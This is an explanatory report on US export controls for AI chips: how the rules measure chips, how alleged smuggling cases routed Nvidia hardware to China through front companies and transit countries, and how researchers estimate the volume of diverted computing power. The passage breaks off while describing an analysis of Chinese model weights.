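# Diverted AI chips and export-control enforcement: what they mean for AI companies, startups and governments

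## What the export controls cover and what counts as diversion

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful processors to certain countries and buyers, especially China and companies headquartered there. The first of these rules date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Diversion means moving controlled chips, or servers containing them, to a user or country for which nobody held the required licence.

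BIS has described the purpose of the controls in much the same way throughout. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says they restrict China's ability to obtain technologies "to modernize its military capabilities". The dangers it lists include weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military planning, and high-tech surveillance. BIS also wants American firms to keep their technological lead, and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. Its November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, adds that the United States wants the rest of the world to adopt its technology for legitimate business.

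These passages do not list holding back China's civilian AI industry as an aim. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster reads the record more broadly, as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, both military and civilian. In practice the two are hard to separate, since the same chips train military and civilian models.

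### Chips, servers and computing power

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally made for video games. Other AI chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in late 2022. Training a large model takes many chips, so manufacturers mount several in a server, a computer that sits in a rack. Nvidia (2024) lists H100 servers with four or eight chips, each drawing up to 700 watts, so the chips in an eight-chip server can draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the server's other parts. A data centre is a building that supplies power, cooling and network connections to servers, often thousands of them.

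BIS explained why this hardware matters in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training means feeding the model data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Over the past decade, leading developers increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude. A finished model also needs computing power to produce each answer, so a company with many users needs many chips even if it never trains a model.

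BIS observed that the basic designs of models and the supporting code are often public or easy enough to reconstruct. Large clusters of chips are hard to reproduce, and a government can practically control them because they are physical objects that somebody has to buy and ship.

### How the rules measure a chip

Since 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

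TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations, so datasheet figures usually include the doubling already. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

For the H100, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second "with sparsity", a technique by which the chip skips zeros in the data. The rule counts only dense calculation, without that gain, which halves the figure to about 989 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 8-bit figure of 3,958 trillion with sparsity also halves, to 1,979 trillion, and multiplying that by 8 gives the same TPP. When the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

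A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into that category if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from reaching the same total TPP with a larger number of smaller chips. TPP doesn't account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in usefulness.

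Researchers who estimate quantities tend to use a different unit, the H100-equivalent. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. This unit omits the same factors as TPP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and that total can only have grown since.

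### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, created one control-list entry for advanced AI chips and another for computers containing them, and required a licence to send either to China. BIS extended the requirement to Macau in January 2023. The chip entry covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower links.

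BIS concluded that chips below the 2022 line could train AI models nearly as well as those above it. Its October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November of that year, dropped the test of link speed and brought in TPP and performance density. It also reached well beyond China. BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, and it responded with two separate tests:

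- The destination test requires a licence for countries on US lists of concern over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, apart from some close partners. For most of these countries BIS presumed approval.
- The headquarters test looks at the buyer. It requires a licence, wherever the goods are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Here BIS presumed denial.

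The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the most powerful chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to anyone in any country, with easier terms for trusted places and small amounts. One exception let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to the government notice *New BIS License Type C75*. That is about 1,700 H100s.

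Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS told its officials not to enforce it. BIS said in its announcement of the rescission (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. But the text stayed in the regulations until the rule of November 2026 formally rescinded it, and in the meantime sellers had to work out which parts still bound them.

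### Smuggling, resale, rental and licensed sale

News reports often conflate four ways a Chinese company might come to use an American AI chip. US law treated them quite differently before November 2026.

Smuggling is the plainest form of diversion. Sending a controlled data-centre chip to China without a licence broke the rules whether the shipment left from California or from a third country. Hong Kong counts as China for this purpose. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover reexport, the shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another, and many chips made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan that has never entered the United States can therefore need an American licence.

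Resale in a third country could be lawful. Malaysia, for example, was not on the lists used for the destination test, so a distributor could sell H100 servers to a Malaysian-owned company there without a licence, and that company could resell them to another local firm. But if the buyer was the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, the headquarters test applied and the sale needed a licence. Selling without one was diversion, even if the servers stayed in Malaysia.

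Some in the trade understood this differently. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, reported in 2026 that some Chinese AI firms had bought advanced chips legally through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. An unnamed source guessed that they had bought hundreds of thousands, but the report is unclear on whether that means chips or servers, which could be an eightfold difference. BIS denied that there had been a loophole. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, it stated that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023 and that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never suspended it.

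The text supports BIS's position, and the lawyers whom Liu (2026) interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* also called the document more a clarification than a new curb. But the confusion is understandable, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licence requirement, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, acknowledged that companies may have broken the rules inadvertently. BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

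Under rental, or remote access, the customer uses chips over a network without taking possession of them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy an H100 server in Malaysia could rent the same server from a Malaysian owner without one.

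Renting chips was generally allowed until BIS restricted large-scale remote access in November 2026, but separate controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses still applied. BIS warned in May 2025 that those controls could cover chips used to train AI models. It has also since made claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

The last route is a sale that BIS has approved. BIS presumed it would refuse applications to sell the most powerful chips to China until a January 2026 rule moved certain models to case-by-case review. Some sales needed no licence because Nvidia had designed the chips to stay under the limits then in force. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these China-specific chips made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal, from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024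 to April 2025. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore not in itself evidence of diversion. An investigator also needs to know the model, the date of the sale and the details of any licence.

### The path of one server

Suppose a server with eight H100s is being shipped to a cloud company in Malaysia. Its combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 127,000. At least six businesses handle the server or its parts, and ownership and physical possession do not always transfer at the same time.

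Nvidia designs the chip and sends the design to Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Packaging firms then mount the finished silicon so that it can go onto a circuit board. By this stage the chips have changed hands, but Nvidia still decides where they go. Regulators worry here that a Chinese designer might use a front company to get its own chips made. To address this, a January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, has foundries and packagers presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is controlled.

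A server maker buys the chips and builds them into a machine with processors, memory and networking. That purchase is the first sale that matters for diversion, because after it the chip seller no longer chooses who gets the chips. Export controls still apply to the server if it contains even one chip over the limit.

The server maker may sell directly to the cloud company, or to a distributor who finds the buyer. With a distributor in between, three sales separate Nvidia from the cloud company, and Nvidia relies mainly on what others report about that customer. Each seller has to ask again where the next buyer is headquartered, and even an honest answer from the first buyer doesn't identify the third.

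A freight forwarder, the company that arranges transport, then takes possession of the goods without owning them, and works from the address and description on the paperwork. Since late 2023, US exporters have had to state the control classification of these chips and servers on the commercial invoice so that foreign recipients know what they are getting, which helps those who want to comply. A server built in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia does not pass through US customs, so US officers have no occasion to inspect it.

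Up to three companies may be involved with a server at a data centre. One owns the building, another owns the server, and a third rents the computing power and controls what the chips calculate. The server's owner can later sell it to a buyer in the same country, which the EAR treat as an in-country transfer, or ship it abroad, which is a reexport. American licensing rules apply to both. By then the designer, the server maker and the distributor have all been paid, and the company deciding whether to sell or ship the server may have dealt only with the distributor.

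## How controlled chips reach restricted buyers

US prosecutors have described a similar route in the main diversion cases they have brought since 2025. A company that looks like an ordinary customer buys the chips, usually inside the United States. Its export paperwork names a country for which the shipment would need no licence. Someone there, or elsewhere along the route, then sends the chips on to a Chinese buyer. At each stage a seller, freight company or official had something to check, but mostly they could compare it only with what the buyer had told them.

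### Where the cases stand

Two Houston defendants, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, a later version of the H100 with more memory. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reported that Hao Global sold chips worth that amount to Chinese businesses. But the Department of Justice's figure includes attempted exports, so some of the chips may never have arrived. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due on 18 February 2026.

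The pleas stayed sealed until December 2025, when prosecutors announced them together with two arrests and called the investigation Operation Gatekeeper. Benlin Yuan runs a Virginia IT services company with a parent company in Beijing, and Fanyue Gong owns a technology company in New York. Prosecutors accuse both of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI technology company. The fullest account of the route comes from the case against Yuan. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent, sets out the evidence for his arrest. Such a statement has to show only probable cause, a much lower bar than proof at trial.

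Agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in Los Angeles in August 2025. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses them of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China through their company, ALX Solutions, from October 2022 to July 2025. Prosecutors did not name the chip model in the announcement but quoted a description of it as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market". Geng and Yang face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. They entered no pleas at their first hearing, and the court scheduled their arraignment for 11 September 2025.

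Greg Lui, the defendant in the newest of these cases, has been indicted but not convicted. An indictment means that a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges. The headline on the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) nevertheless omits the word "alleged", and Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) presents the prosecutors' account as fact. According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), the grand jury returned the indictment on 29 September 2026, and the court unsealed it after agents arrested Lui on 1 October. The three counts are conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors say that Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, bought controlled servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

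### A buyer that looks legitimate

A sale between American companies normally needs no export licence. The seller relies on the customer's registration details and the customer's own written statement of who will use the chips and for what.

Fox says that a Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of chips from a single American supplier. The company appears to be Hao Global, because the owner, dates and chips match. In March 2025 it arranged to collect some of the chips from the supplier's distribution centre, and they went to a logistics warehouse in New York. Dennis reports that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". Such a company had no obvious use for the chips and no obvious means of paying for them. More than $50 million in wire transfers came from China, and Fox traced at least $1.5 million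 directly to the Hong Kong logistics company. The supplier probably saw only a payment from its own customer.

Some of these buyers would have failed even a simple check. Agents who visited the Colorado address of a company named on related export filings found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and they found no valid bank account for it. After BIS detained a shipment, Yuan's alleged associates discussed which company to present as the buyer. One of them circulated a document conceding that a second Colorado firm was "a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny".

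Other buyers had real businesses, so checking that a company exists isn't enough. Yuan's company had offices and employees and sold data-centre services. EarthMade's website offered a range of servers for sale (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty. In a Tampa case, by contrast, prosecutors say the buyer was a supposed real-estate company that had never completed a property deal.

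A better check is whether the purchase makes sense for that customer. The chips in a hundred eight-chip H100 servers can draw up to 560 kilowatts. A customer who intends to run them needs to have arranged that much power somewhere, and can tell the seller where. A reseller won't run the chips itself, so the seller has to ask about the reseller's customer.

### A destination that needs no licence

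An exporter, or a freight forwarder acting for it, has to file an electronic declaration for any shipment from the United States that is worth $2,500 or more, or that needs a licence, whatever its value. The declaration covers the goods, their destination and whether they need a licence. Customs and Border Protection runs the system, but the exporter supplies the information. Knowingly filing false information is a crime, but to detect it an official has to compare the declaration with something else, such as the contents of the box.

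According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the paperwork in the Los Angeles case named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the shipments left, because exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time. The Department of Justice also accuses ALX Solutions of falsely describing the chips in a December 2024 shipment. If that is right, neither the destination nor the description alone would have given an officer a reason to stop the goods.

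The Houston investigators found a similar pattern with Canada. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations stating that the goods needed no licence and that their final destination was an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. That is an unusual final destination, since goods normally pass through such facilities on the way to somewhere else. Employees told Fox's colleagues that someone in Hong Kong was directing the shipments. The government had been receiving the declarations since March, but agents searched for them only in May, the month they learned of suspicious pallets in a New Jersey warehouse.

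Freight companies had clues as well. Orders to the American logistics company that stored the pallets typically listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. One of the company's representatives had seen the goods during a test and knew they carried Nvidia's name. Somebody then covered the original labels with false ones before the next company took over, so each firm further along the route had fewer clues.

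A smaller shipment shows how quickly the stated destination could change. In June 2025, agents followed 85 A100s, the generation before the H100, from Yuan's office in Virginia to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. The packing slip listed a company in Germany. Three days after visiting the warehouse, the agents learned that the chips were booked to Taiwan with a different forwarder and new commercial documents. A company in Singapore had signed the end-user statements. BIS stopped the shipment before its flight. A forwarder that takes over a shipment at short notice may not know what the earlier papers contained, so it's worth asking the warehouse as well as the customer.

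To make this stage harder, the Commerce Department said on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, EconoTimes reported. Exporters who need a licence must submit their customer to BIS for review before shipping, rather than simply declare that none is required. The requirement would have covered the declared destinations in the Los Angeles case and the route in the Lui indictment, but not the Houston declarations for Canada or the later paperwork for Germany and Taiwan.

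### A transfer in a transit country

The next company to receive the goods is often another freight forwarder, which sends them on when it gets new instructions. The forwarder works from the invoice and the bill of lading, the carrier's document that names the recipient. The Department of Justice counted at least 21 ALX shipments to shipping and forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Such companies don't train AI models, so papers that named them as recipients did not show who would use the chips.

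The source of the payments was the clearest warning sign. ALX Solutions received nothing from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting. Its payments came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. A freight forwarder normally sees the shipping papers and a bank sees the payments, so neither could easily spot the mismatch alone. The seller can compare the two, but here the seller was the company that prosecutors have accused.

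The same comparison would have been less useful against EarthMade. It received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to Kovar's account of the indictment, so the money came from one of the countries the servers were going to. But it was strange for shipping companies to be paying for so much computer equipment. In one transaction, prosecutors say, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another alleged member of the scheme later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China, which could help investigators but came too late to stop the shipment.

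American officials rarely get a chance to intervene at this point. The reexport to China needs a US licence, but the goods leave from a foreign port, so nobody has to file a US customs declaration. Whether local officers inspect the goods depends on the transit country's laws and priorities.

Some shipments seem to have skipped this stage. Fox found papers for three pallets in March 2025 that named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. The papers gave the same false description used for other Nvidia hardware in the investigation, and agents believe these pallets also contained AI chips. Because the destination was Hong Kong, an honest description would have shown that the shipment needed a licence. A smuggler who successfully hides the contents may not need to hide the destination with a stop in Malaysia or Singapore.

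### Delivery to China

By the last stage, the buyers are the people most interested in checking the goods. BIS had detained about $30.3 million worth of hardware from the New Jersey warehouse, including 91 boards with eight H200s each, but the intended recipients thought an undercover agent had stolen it. According to Fox, they agreed to pay $1 million to get it back, but first sent six people to inspect it, at least four of them from Yuan's company. Agents watched them open every box and check the contents against an inventory. Fox describes no seller or forwarder checking the goods as thoroughly.

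The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, from July 2025, reported that companies in China could legally receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips. Its reporters found Chinese distributors selling B200s, which are more powerful than H200s, to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases by universities and research institutions, which are closer to the state, as one likely path for restricted chips.

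Prosecutors have said less about who ends up using the hardware in their cases. In a statement published by the Department of Justice, an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold technology to the Chinese government. Kovar describes one transaction in detail but identifies the recipient only as a China-based buyer. A server can also change hands after delivery, so a customs record from Hong Kong or mainland China doesn't necessarily identify the organisation that runs it.

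Besides establishing the route, prosecutors in a criminal case have to show what the defendants knew, and they rely heavily on messages to do so. Agents in Los Angeles say phones they seized contained discussions about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade the law. In the Yuan case, Fox quotes a series of group chats.

Losing evidence like that could seriously damage a prosecution, and it has happened at least once. EconoTimes looked at five prosecutions and reported a decision excluding key evidence, but did not name the case or describe the evidence, so it is unclear which charges the ruling affects or how badly. Excluding evidence does not by itself acquit a defendant. The government can usually appeal before trial or continue with its remaining evidence. If a judge excludes the contents of a phone, shipping and bank records might still support the case, but it would be harder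 to prove if the government needed the phone's messages to show intent.

### Why the routes pay

Restricted chips cost more in China than elsewhere. One industry executive estimated the markup through intermediaries at 30–50% in 2025, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The premium varies over time. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* reported that prices had recently fallen because supply had grown and buyers were panicking less.

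The 27 servers in the Lui indictment cost about $281,000 each. A markup of 30–50% would add $84,000 to $141,000 per server, or roughly $2.3 million to $3.8 million for the order. The front company, the forwarders and the Chinese distributor would have to share that, and some would cover freight and the risk of losing a shipment. Even so, markups of this size make the $1 million payment in New Jersey look quite rational. A 30% markup on $30.3 million of hardware would be about $9 million, and the alternative was to lose both the markup and the hardware.

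Transport is cheap by comparison because the chips are worth so much for their size. Three trucks came to collect the $30.3 million shipment. In 2024, Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* described an even smaller operation, uncovered by *The Wall Street Journal*, in which a Chinese student received $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs. Each chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars, so the fee was less than 1% of the chips' value.

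Older chips can still be valuable enough to divert. BIS valued the 85 A100s from Yuan's office at about $663,000, or $7,800 each, although Nvidia had already released two newer generations of data-centre chip. The A100s travelled in 26 boxes on one pallet.

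## How much computing power has been diverted and what it is worth to AI developers

Court cases cover only detected shipments, so their total can't show the size of the whole trade. Researchers start from known cases, or from what sellers in China advertise, and guess how much they are missing. Their central estimates suggest that well over 100,000 controlled chips reached China in 2024 and considerably more in 2025, but the ranges are very wide.

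### Epoch AI's count from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much computing power has been smuggled into China. It makes one estimate from evidence of diversion and another from evidence of resale. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and be acquired by someone in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree if both are sound. They cover only hardware that physically entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

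To estimate how much computing power was diverted, Epoch AI listed the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The listed allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90% of the total. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 come from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. The Hao Global case in Houston adds only 1,776.

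Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers got there, because prosecutors say most did but have quantified only $510 million worth. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China. It also reduces its estimate for the whole list by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

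Epoch AI then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is that 25% of diverted computing power has been detected, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. No data on chip smuggling exist to support this estimate, so Epoch AI looked at detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually uncover the earlier shipments.

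To combine these guesses, Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many times, and the spread of the totals gives the range. A rough calculation by hand comes out close. Taking the middle value for each case leaves about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and the 20% cut reduces that to 153,000. Then:

- at 25% detection, the total is about 610,000
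- at 10% detection, it is about 1.5 million
- at 80% detection, it is about 190,000

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the input with the least evidence behind it.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI took its vendor figures for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *The Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 distributors in July 2024, and Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number was between about half and double that figure. They put each vendor's sales at between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 vendors selling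 1,500 chips each would sell about 112,000 a year.

Epoch AI made several changes to this model. Grunewald and Fist had drawn one average sales figure for all vendors, which makes the range unrealistically wide. Epoch AI also let sales vary by vendor, but kept a shared shock that moves the whole market, because treating vendors as fully independent would make the range too narrow. It allowed for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The *Financial Times* had found one vendor that sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI also added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without going through the market. The resale median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

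Some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The $1 billion of smuggled hardware that the *Financial Times* reported may include servers from the Super Micro indictment, and Epoch AI could not tell how many. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, with more weight on diversion, rather than adding them, which would count the shared chips twice. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

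Averaging the draws, however, pulls the combined median towards the higher estimate, even though the lower one has more weight. This happens because both distributions include some very large values. For example, averaging a draw of 300,000 with one of 2 million gives more than a million. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both estimates rely on several of the same press reports, so the published range is probably somewhat too narrow.

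Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 diverted H100-equivalents to that total makes the diverted share about a third. The share would be just under 20% at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

### How the 2024 estimate differs

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate covers two years rather than one and counts H100-equivalents rather than chips, so its median, which is almost five times as high, is not directly comparable. Epoch AI has also compared the figures on the same basis. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

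| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | Total | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The two medians for 2024 differ by only about a quarter when measured in chips. They differ more in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s (83%, against 67% for Grunewald and Fist) and fewer were old A100s. The choice of unit matters even more for 2025, because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, and each of those counts as more than two H100s.

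Grunewald and Fist also used a different method, modelling two smuggling routes rather than adjusting a list of known cases to account for undetected ones. In the first route, shell companies buy small amounts from resellers. In the second, real cloud companies in Asia order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the shell companies mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that their framework was wrong. The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list look more like the cloud route, though much of that alleged activity took place in 2025.

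Grunewald and Fist expected their estimate to be too high in one respect, because they had concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than on how it could fail. Some online vendors may also have nothing to sell, but a search of online listings would miss the largest sellers, who have little reason to advertise. Epoch AI's diversion estimate would be too high if many of the allegations are false or if investigators catch more than a quarter of the trade, and too low if they catch less than a quarter.

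Epoch AI's resale estimate takes its main inputs from the earlier study, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, also takes its main inputs from that study and puts the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. All three depend heavily on press reporting as well. In October 2023, before most of the press investigations, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later median was eleven times that number.

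### Newer evidence, and Nvidia's answer

Since April, researchers have turned to trade records. C4ADS found only 50 shipments openly identifiable as restricted chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Comparing what two countries report about the same trade is more promising. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. That estimate assumes the whole gap consists of AI servers, which is unlikely, but it also covers only one of the routes into China.

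The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published in November, said that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. The number would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling and other equipment, but the chips' total computing power could still exceed the top of Epoch AI's range if enough of them are Blackwells. SemiAnalysis's figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

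SemiAnalysis keeps most of its data private, but it published some of the trade evidence on 4 December. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of the gap could come from differences in how they record trade. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so even a legal server that travels through Malaysia adds to the gap. The customs category also includes ordinary servers.

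Prices are better evidence. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is more than the $281,000 each in the Lui indictment and far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Part of that trade could be licensed, because Washington allowed the sale of H200s to mainland China in December 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 have entered since then. They would fill 5,000 eight-chip servers, worth about $2 billion at the average values above.

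Grunewald also cites a report by *The Information* that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is more than Epoch AI's entire list, but the report relies on two people who know the executive, and the figure may overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Nvidia's position on diversion has changed considerably. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Late that year, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, and in November 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one". But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses.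 It also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

If Nvidia is right that it has found all of Megaspeed's chips, removing Megaspeed from Epoch AI's list lowers the hand calculation above from about 610,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000. Diversion would still be large, but the estimate would depend even more on the Super Micro case, which no court has decided.

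### Which developers used the chips

Chinese developers have trained most of their prominent models on American chips. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. The others did not necessarily use diverted chips. DeepSeek, for example, developed V3 and R1, the models that made it famous around the start of 2025, on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

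In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published technical evidence on newer models in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The group examined weights that Chinese companies had released. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of them can survive training. A chip generates these numbers on many parallel threads, so the pattern depends partly on the hardware. The group searched for the combination of starting seed and thread count that best reproduced each pattern.

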